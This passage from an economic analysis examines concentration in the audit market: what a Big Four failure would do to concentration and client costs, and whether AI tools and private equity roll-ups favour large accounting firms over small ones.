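Concentration would rise less if challengers won a larger share of the released clients than they did in 2002. If they took a quarter of KPMG's fees, the index would rise to between 2,800 and 2,900, which is lower than in the first calculation but still well above today's level.

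GAO ran a similar simulation for the United States, using audit fees for 2006. It removed the smallest of the Big Four and distributed that firm's clients as Andersen's had been distributed. The index for all public companies rose from 2,300 to roughly 3,000. A merger between the two smallest Big Four firms would have raised it to 3,124. For the largest companies, the same merger would have raised the index from 2,558 to 3,476.

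Governments have much more power over a merger than over a failure, although a failure leaves the market nearly as concentrated. The Department of Justice can go to court to stop a merger, and in 1998 its objections helped persuade Ernst & Young and KPMG to abandon theirs. After a failure, clients choose new auditors one at a time, so there is no deal to block. An official told GAO that the department's competition lawyers could study such a market from public information and advise other regulators, but had no authority to open a formal investigation.

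### What a failure would cost clients

The index does not measure harm to clients, which Gerakos and Syverson (2015) estimated in dollars in *Competition in the Audit Market*. They first estimated how much US public companies valued audits by each of the Big Four, treating the four as different products because a company may prefer one firm for its specialists or its knowledge of the business. They then calculated how much consumer surplus clients would lose if one firm disappeared. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what it does pay. If a bank would pay up to $12 million for its favourite auditor and $11 million for its second choice, and both charge $10 million, losing the favourite reduces the bank's surplus by $1 million even though its bill stays the same.

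The loss came to between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion, compared with the $11 billion that public companies paid in audit fees in 2010. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative. This loss estimate covers only the lost option of hiring the missing firm. Weaker competition among the remaining three could also raise fees by $470 million to $580 million a year, or 4 to 5 percent of the 2010 total. By the same method, a rule that made companies change auditor every ten years would cost them about $2.7 billion, more than the loss of a firm.

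GAO's statistical model implies a smaller effect on fees. Among the largest companies, those in industries where the audit market was 10 percent more concentrated than average paid about half a percent more. This would suggest that a rise in the index from 2,300 to 3,000, or about 30 percent, increases fees by only 1.5 percent. Gerakos and Syverson's estimate is probably the better guide because they modelled a firm's exit directly, although they too had to extrapolate from a market with four firms.

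Neither calculation includes the effects on investors. If a company values its auditor for being lenient, Gerakos and Syverson's method counts the loss of that auditor as a cost, even though shareholders might be better off without it. Their estimate also leaves out what investors would lose if accounts came out late or the remaining firms grew careless.

### Whether the market could absorb another failure

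An audit firm can fail even if the government decides not to prosecute it. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990, partly because of a series of lawsuits that damaged its reputation. GAO counted at least ten private settlements or awards of $100 million or more against audit firms from 1998 to 2007. In 2007 a jury awarded $521.7 million against BDO Seidman, the sixth-largest firm, but an appeals court later threw out the verdict. Some officials from the largest firms and the insurance industry said the firms had no insurance for the very largest claims, because it wasn't available and because the firms feared that more cover would encourage bigger lawsuits.

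Some people in the industry think another failure would cause a crisis. In Accountancy Age's *Big Four dominance 'dangerously high'*, Steve Maslin of Grant Thornton warned that international markets could fall into "disarray" if the Big Four became three. His firm had found that the Big Four did up to 99 percent of large public company audits in the world's eight largest economies. Grant Thornton had an interest in making the danger sound severe, because it would gain if large companies responded by hiring smaller auditors.

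Andersen's collapse is good evidence against predicting disarray when a large audit firm fails. More than a thousand of its clients had new auditors by the end of 2002, within ten months of the indictment. The SEC gave Andersen's clients more time to file audited accounts and set up telephone lines for companies and investors with questions. GAO found no evidence that the consolidation of audit firms, including Andersen's disappearance, had affected companies' ability to raise money or the working of the securities markets. Andersen's auditors went to work for other firms that needed them.

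Changing auditors was still expensive for the clients. In GAO's 2003 survey, 92 percent of large companies said moving to a new auditor would be difficult, although most thought identifying candidates would be easy. In a separate survey about rotating auditors, which GAO cites, more than two-thirds of the companies and audit firms said a change would probably raise the combined cost of the first year's audit by more than 30 percent.

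Andersen's clients also had some advantages that a failing firm's clients might not have today. They could choose among four other large firms, and many switched before the SEC adopted its stricter independence rules in March 2003. If five firms of equal size become four, each survivor has to take on 25 percent more work, and if four become three, 33 percent more. The failed firm's staff could do much of that work, as Andersen's did, but the firms that hired them would still have their own conflicts of interest. Switching also worked because the rivals did not share Andersen's troubles, which might not be true if every firm relied on the same faulty AI tool.

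Timing also helped in 2002. Most American companies end their financial year in December and publish audited accounts by the end of March, so Andersen had finished many of that year's audits when prosecutors charged it in March. Its clients had most of a year before the next audits were due. If a Big Four firm failed in January, hundreds of large companies would need new auditors in the few weeks when the other three were busiest. Regulators could extend the deadlines again, but investors would wait longer for audited figures from a large part of the stock market.

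## When AI gives large firms a cost advantage, and when it does not

A large firm can disappear through a merger as well as a failure. Audit firms merged in 1989 and 1998 partly to spread the cost of new computer systems over more clients. AI could also encourage mergers, but only if it gives large firms savings that small ones can't match, and that depends on which costs it cuts.

### A large firm and a small one

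The average cost of a job, such as one audit, has three parts:

average cost = (fixed cost ÷ number of jobs) + labour per job + AI usage per job

An audit firm's fixed cost includes its manuals, training, software and quality control. Its labour cost is the pay of the people who do the job. Its AI usage cost is what it pays a model provider or software vendor each time its staff use an AI tool.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a large firm does 5,000 jobs a year and a small one does 50. Before AI, each firm has a fixed cost of $2 million a year and spends $100,000 on labour for each job. The fixed cost comes to $400 a job at the large firm and $40,000 at the small one.

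Then the large firm builds its own AI tools. Its fixed cost rises to $20 million, but the combined cost of labour and AI usage falls to $42,000 a job. The small firm buys tools from a vendor. Its fixed cost rises only to $2.2 million, and its labour and AI usage cost falls to $50,000 a job.

| Case | Large firm's cost per job | Small firm's cost per job | Small firm's cost ÷ large firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
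| Before AI | $100,400 | $140,000 | 1.4 |
| Large firm builds tools, small firm buys them | $46,000 | $94,000 | 2.0 |
| Bought tools also cut the small firm's fixed cost to $0.5 million | $46,000 | $60,000 | 1.3 |

In the second case, AI makes the small firm much cheaper than it was, but the ratio of its cost to the large firm's still rises. The large firm's better tools explain little of this rise. If it bought the same tools as the small firm, its cost would be $50,440 per job and the ratio would still be almost 1.9. The ratio rises mainly because labour used to be most of the cost at both firms, so the small firm's overhead was modest by comparison. If AI cut labour and usage to $10,000 per job at both firms and left each firm's fixed costs at $2.2 million, the small firm would cost more than five times as much as the large one.

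The gap in dollars grows much less, from $39,600 to $48,000. A client that paid $39,600 extra for a local auditor who knew its business might well pay another $8,400, but one that wants the cheapest acceptable audit will notice that the small firm now charges twice as much as the large one.

The small firm's prospects therefore depend on its overhead. A bought tool could reduce it by supplying current audit programmes, answering staff questions about accounting standards and checking files for missing evidence, work the firm would otherwise pay specialists to do. Cutting $1.5 million from the original fixed cost saves the small firm $30,000 a job and the large firm $300.

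### When it pays to build

Building costs more at the start and less on each job, so it pays only above a certain number of jobs, *N*. At the break-even point the two average costs are equal:

$20,000,000 ÷ N + $42,000 = $2,200,000 ÷ N + $50,000

$17,800,000 ÷ N = $8,000

N = 2,225

In this example, a firm with 5,000 jobs would do better to build and a firm with 1,000 would do better to buy, but the result is sensitive to the vendor's price. If competition among vendors cut the buyer's labour and usage costs from $50,000 to $45,000, the break-even point would rise to about 5,900 jobs, and the larger firm would also do better to buy.

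If systems cost less to build, firms would need fewer jobs to justify building their own. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that AI coding assistants let people quickly write a narrow tool for a temporary need and then throw it away. If the large firm's $20 million system cost only $5 million, a firm with 350 jobs could justify building one.

AI is often expected to favour large firms because models are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) makes this point and adds that it may strengthen firms that develop or acquire superior AI. But when an audit firm rents a general model, the provider bears the development cost and spreads it across its customers in every industry. These economies of scale could therefore concentrate the market for models with little effect on the market for audits.

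### Concentration without economies of scale

Large firms can have low costs even when their size is not the cause. Doogar and Easley (1998), in *Concentration without differentiation*, built a model in which clients choose auditors on price alone and a firm gains nothing from being big. GAO worked with them to run the model on 2002 data.

In the model, each firm has a fixed number of partners and hires as many other staff as it needs. Doubling both would double the number of audits, so there are no economies of scale. Every firm bids what the extra audit would cost it. The client takes the lowest bid and pays the second-lowest bid. Clients keep moving until none can find a cheaper auditor.

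Firms with more staff per partner win clients because a junior's hour costs much less than a partner's. Suppose a partner's hour costs $500 and a staff hour $100. A firm that uses 100 partner hours and 500 staff hours on an audit spends $100,000. One that does the same audit with 50 partner hours and 600 staff hours spends $85,000 and gets the client. Based on GAO's figures for American operations in 2002, the Big Four had about 7.7 professional staff per partner and the next four firms had about 5.2.

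GAO ran the model on 5,448 companies. The model predicted that the Big Four would audit 64.0 percent of them, and they actually audited 62.2 percent. Among companies with more than $250 million in assets, it predicted 96.3 percent, and the actual share was 97.0 percent. So the market could have been this concentrated even if large firms had no market power over their clients.

The match is weaker for individual firms. In a version where companies could change auditor at no cost, Deloitte's share rose from 15 to 22 percent and KPMG's fell from 14 to 11. The main simulation also began with each company at its real auditor, which may explain part of the match. The staffing figures covered whole firms, including tax and consulting staff.

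In a further simulation, GAO separated the effect of size from that of staffing by merging the five largest firms below the Big Four, which had a combined predicted market share of 4.5 percent. The merged firm's share fell to 4.2 percent if it kept the old staffing ratios and rose to 11.2 percent if it matched the Big Four's ratio. Merging alone brought no gain, and a firm that could match the Big Four's staffing without merging would also have gained share.

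### If AI does the juniors' work

In this model, AI can widen the large firm's cost advantage, even though that advantage comes from having many juniors, whose work AI is best placed to take over. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the staff hours at both firms for a negligible price. The small firm's audit then takes 100 partner hours and 100 staff hours and costs $60,000, while the large firm's takes 50 partner hours and 120 staff hours and costs $37,000. The large firm's advantage grows from $15,000 to $23,000 because most of the remaining cost is partners' time, and the large firm uses half as much of it.

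That calculation assumes that partners at the small firm keep working as many hours as before. But they may have put in 100 hours only because they had too few people to delegate to. In that case, they can delegate to an AI tool, their hours also fall to 50, and the cost falls to $37,000. The large firm then has no cost advantage, and the model gives no reason to expect concentration.

Which of these happens depends on why large firms need fewer partner hours. A general AI model will give small firms a substitute if the reason is a supply of juniors, but not if it is better methods and specialists on call. In 2003, some smaller firms told GAO that they struggled to keep talented staff, especially specialists, from leaving for the Big Four, which suggests that staff shortages are at least part of the explanation.

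### Spending to stay ahead

Cheap AI might not let new firms into the top of the market, because of the spending race in John Sutton's theory, which Sirois and colleagues applied to auditing. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because each firm decides how much to spend and can't get the money back.

In the model, firms decide whether to enter the market, then how much to invest in technology, and then how many audits to sell. If *N* identical firms share a market worth *S* in fees, each earns *S/N²* before fixed costs. In a market worth $10 billion, four firms earn $625 million each and five earn $400 million each. Firms compete by spending more on technology until that spending uses up this profit and no other firm wants to enter.

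In Sutton's standard version, the number of firms in a very large market settles where

(N − 1)² ÷ N = γ ÷ 2

Here γ (gamma) measures how fast the cost of further improvement rises. When γ is high, spending more soon does little to improve a firm's audits. The market supports four firms when γ is 4.5, but only three when it is about 2.7.

The price of technology does not appear in this equation. If AI tools became ten times cheaper, each firm would buy more of them to keep up with the others and would spend as much as before, so falling prices alone would not bring a fifth large firm into the market. AI would affect the number of large firms through γ. If a firm could keep improving its audits by spending more on AI, γ would fall and the market might support only three large firms. If all AI tools soon reached much the same standard, extra spending would do little to improve audits, γ would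 rise and there would be room for more than four.

A firm has no reason to join the race to invest in technology if its clients only want an audit that satisfies the regulator, so small firms can survive beside the large ones. Some evidence suggests that earlier technology favoured the top firms. Sirois and colleagues cite a study of Taiwan in which the Big Four's productivity grew faster than other firms' between 1993 and 2003, particularly because they had accumulated more computer equipment and software.

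### What small firms can't easily rent

Large firms have more data, an advantage that a small firm can't simply buy. Law and Shen (2024) report in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* that audit firms trained their early AI systems on their own past audits to find where serious errors tend to occur. In 1.8 percent of cases in their sample, the auditor either warned that a client might fail and it did not go bankrupt within a year, or gave no warning before a bankruptcy. At that rate, a firm with 50 listed clients has about one such case a year to learn from, while a firm with 5,000 has 90. General models, already trained on huge amounts of text, reduce this advantage but do not supply confidential audit files.

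Testing a tool is another fixed cost. If a tool catches the error in all 300 test cases with known errors, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of such errors. A large firm can put together 300 cases from its archives, test once and rely on the result for thousands of jobs, while a small firm may not have seen 300 serious errors in its history. A vendor could run the test for many small firms, but those firms would then depend on the vendor's word and on the same tool.

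AI also changes liability little. Shareholders of a failed bank can sue its auditor for the same sum whether people or software missed the fraud. In GAO's 2003 survey of accounting firms, 38 of 46 said that lawsuits and insurance had raised their costs to a moderate or great extent. Most small firms lacked enough capital to spread the risk, and some had dropped or were thinking of dropping their listed clients. If AI let a small firm take on a much bigger client, the firm's possible losses would grow much faster than its staff.

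Reputation also favors large firms. Of the 148 large companies that answered GAO, 121 said an auditor's reputation or name recognition was of great or very great importance to their choice. Only quality ranked higher. A small firm could earn clients' trust by publishing good inspection results for many years, but AI won't speed up that process.

A firm can gain some advantages of scale without being large. In *Evidence of Industry Scale Effects on Audit Hours, Billing Rates, and Pricing*, Dekeyser, Gaeremynck and Willekens studied all the private-company audits that one Big Four firm did in Belgium in 2000. Its offices worked more efficiently in industries where they had more clients. An office that audits forty hospitals learns what a hospital's accounts should look like, and a small firm that audits only hospitals could learn the same thing.

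### What has become cheap

AI model prices have fallen so fast that they may soon be a minor part of the cost of an audit. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year, and cited earlier estimates for two mathematics tests that ranged from about threefold to more than twentyfold. The estimates differ because cheap models became good at some tests sooner than others.

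In the earlier example, the buyer pays $8,000 more per job than the builder. If all of that were the price of AI usage, a 13-fold fall in one year would reduce it to about $600 and raise the break-even point for building from 2,225 jobs to almost 29,000. But vendors also charge for support, sales and their own testing, and those charges will not fall so fast.

The prices businesses actually pay have fallen more slowly. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March. Providers cut some prices, and customers moved to cheaper models. At 68 cents per million, an audit that used a billion tokens would cost $680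 in AI usage, which is trivial compared with $50,000 of labour.

The 1 percent of Ramp's customers that spend the most on AI pay about $7,200 per employee a month, which would cost a firm of 20 people more than $1.7 million a year. Roytburg also quotes Citadel Securities on a split between the most advanced AI, which a few technology-heavy firms can afford, and the everyday AI that other businesses use. But usage costs rise with the amount of work, so, unlike fixed costs, they do not favour large firms unless those firms can negotiate a discount.

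The delay before small firms get good models also seems short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A small firm that waits a year can therefore run, in its own office, a model about as good as today's best, without sending client files to anyone. It could still lose clients during that year if rivals' audits improved noticeably.

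Large companies are quicker to adopt AI but do not seem to use it more intensively. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examined which American listed companies had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. Companies in the top 5 percent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted it, but larger adopters used it less per employee. The comparison leaves out small private firms, so it can't show whether a ten-person accounting practice uses AI more or less than Deloitte.

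### Clients and partners

Clients can use the same cheap models to do some of the work themselves. A company that drafts its own routine contracts needs fewer hours from any law firm, large or small. A company cannot audit itself, but it can give its auditor cleaner records. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing* found that, among American listed companies from 2010 to 2022, those that used AI in their internal processes paid lower audit fees. Those that put AI into their products got more scrutiny from their auditors, and AI adopters as a whole saw no systematic change in fees.

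If routine work moves to clients, firms will have to spread their fixed costs over fewer hours of work. This would hurt the small firm in the example more. Losing a fifth of its 50 jobs would raise the average cost of the remaining jobs by $11,000, while the same proportional loss would raise the large firm's average cost by $1,000. A small firm that relies on advice and personal contact might lose fewer of its hours.

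How partners are paid could slow large firms' adoption of AI. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI halves the hours, unless it doubles its rates. Suppose each member of staff bills 1,600 hours a year and brings in $150 an hour more than they cost. Those hours are worth about $1.85 million a year to each partner at a large firm with 7.7 staff per partner, and $1.25 million at a smaller firm with 5.2. Partners at the large firm have more to lose if clients refuse to pay for hours that nobody worked. A partner who retires in three years will also pay for new systems that mostly benefit younger colleagues.

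A new firm with no juniors and no hourly revenue to protect can charge a fixed price from its first day. Large firms can also charge fixed fees, as they do for many audits. They then have a strong reason to adopt AI, because they keep the savings until the client negotiates a lower fee. So hourly billing is more of an obstacle to adopting AI in law than in audit.

### The first AI tools in audit firms

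Two teams of researchers studied how hiring AI specialists affected audit firms in the 2010s, before general models that anyone could rent. Both found that audits improved by some measures, but they disagreed about the effects on jobs and fees.

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to count AI specialists at the 36 largest American audit firms from 2010 to 2019. When a firm's share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the firms typically differed) over three years, its clients were 5.0 percent less likely to have to correct their accounts later. Audit fees were 0.9 percent lower after one year and 2.1 percent lower after three. Accounting staff fell by 7.1 percent after four years, and almost all the loss was among juniors, whose number fell by 11.8 percent.

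The improvement was similar at the Big Four and at the other firms, which is mild evidence that AI could benefit more than just the very largest firms. But every firm in the study had at least 100 employees, and they all had to hire specialists. A firm of ten people would not have done that in 2015. Today it might buy a tool instead, and so not appear in a count of AI staff.

Law and Shen studied 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 firms between 2011 and 2019. They counted an office as using AI from the year it first hired an AI employee. These offices later employed 4.3 percent more auditors than comparable offices without AI staff, and audit fees did not change. Law and Shen also repeated the earlier study and concluded that its finding of job losses might not hold in tests that did not control for both firm size and Big Four membership at once. Because the two are closely correlated,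 they think controlling for both may have made the result look more statistically significant than it was.

The offices with AI staff gave more accurate opinions. Their combined rate of mistaken warnings and missed bankruptcies fell by 0.6 percentage points from its average of 1.8 percent, though this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. The offices issued fewer unnecessary warnings but missed as many bankruptcies as before. Serious corrections to published accounts became less common, but the total number of corrections did not fall.

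Hiring an AI specialist may also be a sign of a growing, well-run office. Law and Shen tried to address this using the local supply of people with technology degrees, which affects how easily an office can hire specialists, and their main results on jobs still held. Even so, the evidence that AI caused the better opinions is suggestive at most, and it concerns tools very different from current ones.

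The interviews in the two studies are more relevant to firm size. Law and Shen interviewed 11 experienced partners, mostly from the Big Four. The partners said that firms made AI investment decisions nationally because of the budget and expertise required, while local offices decided whether to use the tools. One partner said he or she had asked the national team for a tool to suit a particular audit and received it. The 17 partners Fedyk and colleagues interviewed, eight of them from outside the Big Four, also described development as highly centralised.

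This is what a fixed cost should produce, because the firm pays once, at the centre, and the benefit depends on how many offices use the tool. If a firm has 5,000 jobs but its partners use the tool on only 2,000, its effective scale is 2,000 jobs, which in the example is too few to justify building the tool. Partners told Law and Shen that use varied with how comfortable each partner was with AI and how ready the client was. A small firm whose three partners all use a bought tool every day could get more from it.

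### When professional knowledge changes quickly

Manuals and models go out of date, so a firm has to keep paying to update them. Klein and Wieczorek argue that AI will favour large firms where professional knowledge is stable and small firms where it changes quickly.

The argument that AI favors large firms starts with management. Instructions and reports lose information at every layer of a hierarchy. If each layer passes on 90 percent of the information it should, only 59 percent survives five layers. If AI reporting tools raised that to 95 percent a layer, 77 percent would survive, and a firm could grow larger before it became unmanageable. If the knowledge a firm uses is stable, the firm can also write it into its systems once and use it for years.

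They argue that where knowledge changes fast, a large firm has to keep rewriting many connected systems. A specialist supplier can track changes in one field, update its own tool without disturbing anything else and share the cost among hundreds of clients. They count law, compliance, medicine and software engineering among these fast-changing fields. Both founded a company that sells infrastructure for this kind of market, and their argument is theoretical, with no data on professional firms.

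It also omits the fixed cost of keeping up with new rules in regulated work, so frequent changes could drive small firms out. *Rising and changing professional knowledge as a barrier to entry* treats growing professional knowledge as an obstacle for newcomers, and describes one country's market for auditing listed companies, where the number of active audit firms fell from 1,109 in 1968 to 84 in 2003. Over the same period, the Big Four's share of audits rose from about 20 percent to above 70 percent. Many other things changed in those 35 years, but the growing body of rules did not protect small firms.

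Either argument can hold, depending on whether a small firm can buy its updates. If a vendor turns each new accounting standard into a revised checklist within days, a small firm can keep up by subscribing. If only an experienced specialist can say how the standard applies to an insurer's contracts, the small firm has to employ one, while a large firm can spread that salary over many insurers. Auditing also includes both changing and stable work. Matching invoices to payments has changed little in decades, so by Klein and Wieczorek's reasoning it should go to large firms, even though a cheap model can now do it for anyone.

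### Agents that can work together

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers a more formal theory of firm size. It distinguishes competence, how well AI does a task, from coordination, how well AI agents work with each other. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind and describe their results as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

In their simplest example, dividing up the work makes a growing firm more productive at first, and then the effort of keeping everyone informed outweighs the gain. The best number of workers is

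best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where *c* is the workers' average coordination score. People in the example have a score of 0.75, which makes the best size 6. A score of 0.9 raises it to about 16, and a score of 0.95 to 34. At a score of 1 or more there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive, and the firm can keep growing until it has saturated its market.

Competence does not appear in the formula, so agents that are twice as good at the work raise output at every firm size without changing the best size. Firms could even become smaller as AI becomes more competent, since a manager with good agents needs fewer colleagues. Firms suddenly become very large only when agents coordinate well enough to cross the threshold.

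Imas and colleagues think current models are still fairly poor at coordinating work. They cite a study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because agents worked at cross purposes or lost information when handing work over. Such AI helps a small firm audit a medium-sized company in one country. It helps that firm much less in auditing a bank with subsidiaries in forty countries, where hundreds of auditors have to agree on what counts as a serious error and pass their findings to the team that signs the opinion.

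If agents learned to coordinate, a small firm might in principle run the bank's audit with a few partners and many agents. The bank would still have to be willing to appoint it, and the firm would need insurance against claims if the bank collapsed. The Big Four already have the bank as a client and licensed staff in most of the forty countries, so they could use the same agents on the audit first.

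## What has happened so far in accounting, law and consulting

Mergers between accounting firms sped up more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after outside investors found a way to invest in the profession. If AI were driving firms together by favouring large ones, mergers should have sped up after that release, when any firm could start using a general AI model.

### Private equity in accounting

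Accountants have traditionally owned their own firms. American rules require certified public accountants to hold the majority of any firm that performs audits. This kept out private equity firms, which buy businesses with money from pension funds and other large investors and usually sell them a few years later. *Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit* (Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl, 2024) describes how investors got around the rule. The accountants keep the audit practice in one company and move tax, consulting and everything else to a new one, and the investors buy part of the new company. The partners usually own shares in it too, and the two companies share a name and a website.

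EisnerAmper made the first big private equity deal in accounting in August 2021, with TowerBrook Capital. By April 2026 private equity owned about 24 of the 100 largest American accounting firms and at least 10 of the top 30, according to CFO Brew's *Accounting enters its private equity ‘flip’ era* (2026). Allan Koltin, who advises firms on such deals, gives a higher figure of about 20 of the 26 largest firms below the Big Four in Britton (2026), *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals*, but he includes firms that sold themselves outright or passed shares to their employees.

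Most of the consolidation in accounting comes after the first investment. *Competition and Consolidation* (International Federation of Accountants) counts about 200 direct investments worldwide by the middle of 2026, followed by nearly 1,200 roll-up purchases of other firms. In 2025, each direct investment led to 7.3 more deals on average. In the United States, 81 of the 500 largest accounting firms took part in an acquisition or sale in 2025, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes business and legal commentary. *Accounting firm M&A on the rise* (Cohn, 2026) reports that deal volume rose 26 percent in 2025 and was still climbing in 2026.

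Generative AI can't have started private equity investment in accounting firms. Borysoff and colleagues list seven investments announced from August 2021 to March 2024, five of them before ChatGPT was released. Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession in Europe, reports a similar pattern there, with little private equity activity from 2015 to 2020 and strong growth afterwards.

Firms gave other reasons for selling. The Wall Street Journal's *Private Equity Has Closer Ties to Companies’ Auditors Than Ever Before* (2024) lists retiring partners, the cost of technology and a shortage of accountants. Retiring partners expect the firm to buy out their shares, and a firm with many partners in their sixties and few in their forties may need an outside investor to provide the cash. AI may have added to the pressure to sell since 2022 by raising technology costs, but these firms would have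 needed new software and new partners without it.

The firms that took private equity money have used it to buy other firms. GAO's interviews about the mergers of the 1980s had suggested that a firm with outside capital might instead buy its technology without merging. Investors who plan to sell in five years have good reason to prefer acquisitions, because buying a firm increases revenue at once, while a new audit system may take years to pay for itself.

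### Higher fees for the same audit

*Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025) is the most thorough study of what happens after private equity investors arrive. It links more than 3,600 private equity deals from 1999 to 2024 to records of mergers, jobs and audit fees. Most of the activity was in large mid-tier firms registered with the PCAOB. John Barrios of Yale reported the size of the effects in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy.

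| What changed | Size of the change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | About 40% more | Within two years |
| Chance that the firm buys another | 30 to 50 percentage points higher | Within three years |
| Non-audit services as a share of revenue | More than 10 percentage points higher | After the investment |
| Chance that the local market for some accounting jobs is among the most concentrated tenth | 8 to 12 percentage points higher | Within five years |
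| Fee for auditing the same benefit plan | 7% to 12% higher | Within one year |
| Fee for auditing the same benefit plan | 20% to 30% higher | Within three to four years |

Some of the 40 percent growth in employment probably came from acquisitions, which move people from one payroll to another. Investors also choose firms they expect to grow, so their investment may not have caused all of the growth.

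The result on fees matters most for the argument about concentration. A fee can rise because the auditor did more work, the client became harder to audit, or the client had no other auditor to switch to. These causes are almost impossible to separate for an ordinary company, which may have bought a subsidiary or moved into a riskier business in the same year that its auditor changed owners.

Abramova and Barrios therefore looked at audits of employee benefit plans, such as company pension schemes. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs these plans and prescribes much of the auditor's work. The rules hardly changed, and a pension scheme is much the same from one year to the next. The researchers followed the same auditor and the same plan before and after the investment and compared the fee with those of similar plans. For example, if a plan paid $20,000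 and similar plans' fees rose to $22,000 over four years, the result implies that this plan would have paid between $26,400 and $28,600, or 20–30% more than the similar plans.

Barrios thinks market power is the more plausible explanation, since extra work or better audits are unlikely in such a standard service. The design is good, but the audits are less uniform than it assumes. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) found that 30 percent of the benefit-plan audits it reviewed for 2020 fell short of professional standards. In an earlier review of audits from 2011, the department found that 76 percent were deficient at firms that did only one or two a year, compared with 12 percent at firms that did at least 100. A firm that grew after an investment might therefore have started doing the work properly and charged more for it. But investors mostly bought mid-sized and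 large firms, which probably had bigger benefit-plan practices and fewer bad audits to begin with.

The timing also raises doubt about how much of the increase came from reduced competition. Fees rose by 7 to 12 percent in the first year, before the new owners could have bought many local rivals. Long-standing clients will put up with a higher bill to avoid switching accountants, and the old partners may have been too friendly or too busy to take advantage of this. If so, part of the increase came from investors using market power that the firms already had. The later increases fit better with a loss of competition, but the study can't separate the two effects.

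This explanation does not involve AI. The data covers deals up to 2024, and many of the price rises happened before AI tools could have changed the cost of an audit much. If AI has since made benefit-plan audits cheaper to carry out, researchers could use the same data in a few years to measure how much of the saving reached the pension schemes.

### Audit quality and rival firms with the same owner

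Private equity could make audits better or worse. IFAC's *Audit Quality* argues that investors want to protect a firm's reputation because the next buyer will pay for it. But the investors own a new company that is legally separate from the audit partnership, which usually shields them if shareholders sue over a bad audit. They share in the profits of a large group but lose much less than the audit partners if the audits fail. Investors also hold a business for about five years, and an accounting fraud can stay hidden longer.

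Borysoff and colleagues proposed a study of how private equity investment in accounting firms affects audits, but reported no results. They would first test whether a listed company's shares fall on the day its auditor announces a deal, as they should if investors think private equity will damage the audit. They would then compare abnormal accruals, audit fees and other measures before and after the deal with those of companies whose auditors had no such investors. They expected difficulties because only seven accounting firms had taken private equity money and because restatements take too many years to appear.

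They also cite research on health care, where private equity ownership was followed by higher death rates in nursing homes and more complications in hospitals. Nursing homes resemble audit firms in that outsiders depend on work they can't easily judge, and states often limit who may own a medical practice. But worse audits could go unnoticed through several changes of owner, because spending too few hours on an audit harms nobody unless the accounts are wrong, whereas having too few nurses on a ward can harm a patient the same night.

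Fewer than 10 percent of private equity investments in accounting firms worldwide involve firms that audit listed companies or other public interest entities, according to IFAC. Those deals have consolidated firms quickly. Investors put money directly into 46 such firms, which have since absorbed 56 others. Some may also stop auditing listed companies, which bring more regulation and legal risk than family businesses do. IFAC warns that this would leave listed companies with less choice of auditor.

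Market shares can understate concentration when the same fund owns several firms. In 2024 New Mountain Capital held controlling stakes in both Grant Thornton and Citrin Cooperman, two of the 25 largest American accounting firms. It sold Citrin Cooperman to Blackstone the following year. If the owner of two such firms stops them competing, they are in effect one larger firm, but the Herfindahl index still counts them as two.

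Private equity investment also makes auditor independence harder to police. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that an accounting firm generally can't audit its private equity investor or the funds that investor manages, but that the rules were less specific about the companies those funds own. A private equity firm may own dozens of these companies, and each one the accounting firm has to turn away has one fewer auditor to choose from.

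### Grant Thornton buys CBIZ

In July 2026 Grant Thornton agreed to buy CBIZ, another of the ten largest American accounting firms. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new top 5 firm*, CBIZ shareholders would receive $55 a share in cash, about 54 percent above the recent average price, and New Mountain Capital would invest more money to support the purchase. CBIZ's benefits and insurance business would become a separate company, also backed by New Mountain.

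Grant Thornton completed its acquisition of CBIZ on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *Grant Thornton Acquisition of CBIZ is a Done Deal*). The deal used about $5.2 billion of equity and debt, according to secwatch.observer's *Grant Thornton Advisors completes $5 billion acquisition of CBIZ* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. It was the largest accounting merger since the one that created PwC in 1998. The combined business has more than 34,500 staff and over $7 billion in annual revenue worldwide, and should rank fifth in the United States, behind the Big Four.

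CBIZ bought Marcum, then one of the 15 largest firms, in 2024. As of 2026, Grant Thornton, CBIZ and Marcum are one group.

In GAO's simulation, merged mid-sized firms gained clients only if they also matched the Big Four's number of staff per partner. Grant Thornton has more people and better access to capital than before, so it may manage this. But investors in these deals mostly buy tax and advisory work, which does little to prepare a firm to audit a multinational bank. Grant Thornton also did much worse than the Big Four in the 2025 inspections that Ho and Flook reported, and its managers will have less time to fix that while they combine the methods of three audit practices. The group will also have to pay interest on any money it borrowed before it can spend on audit technology.

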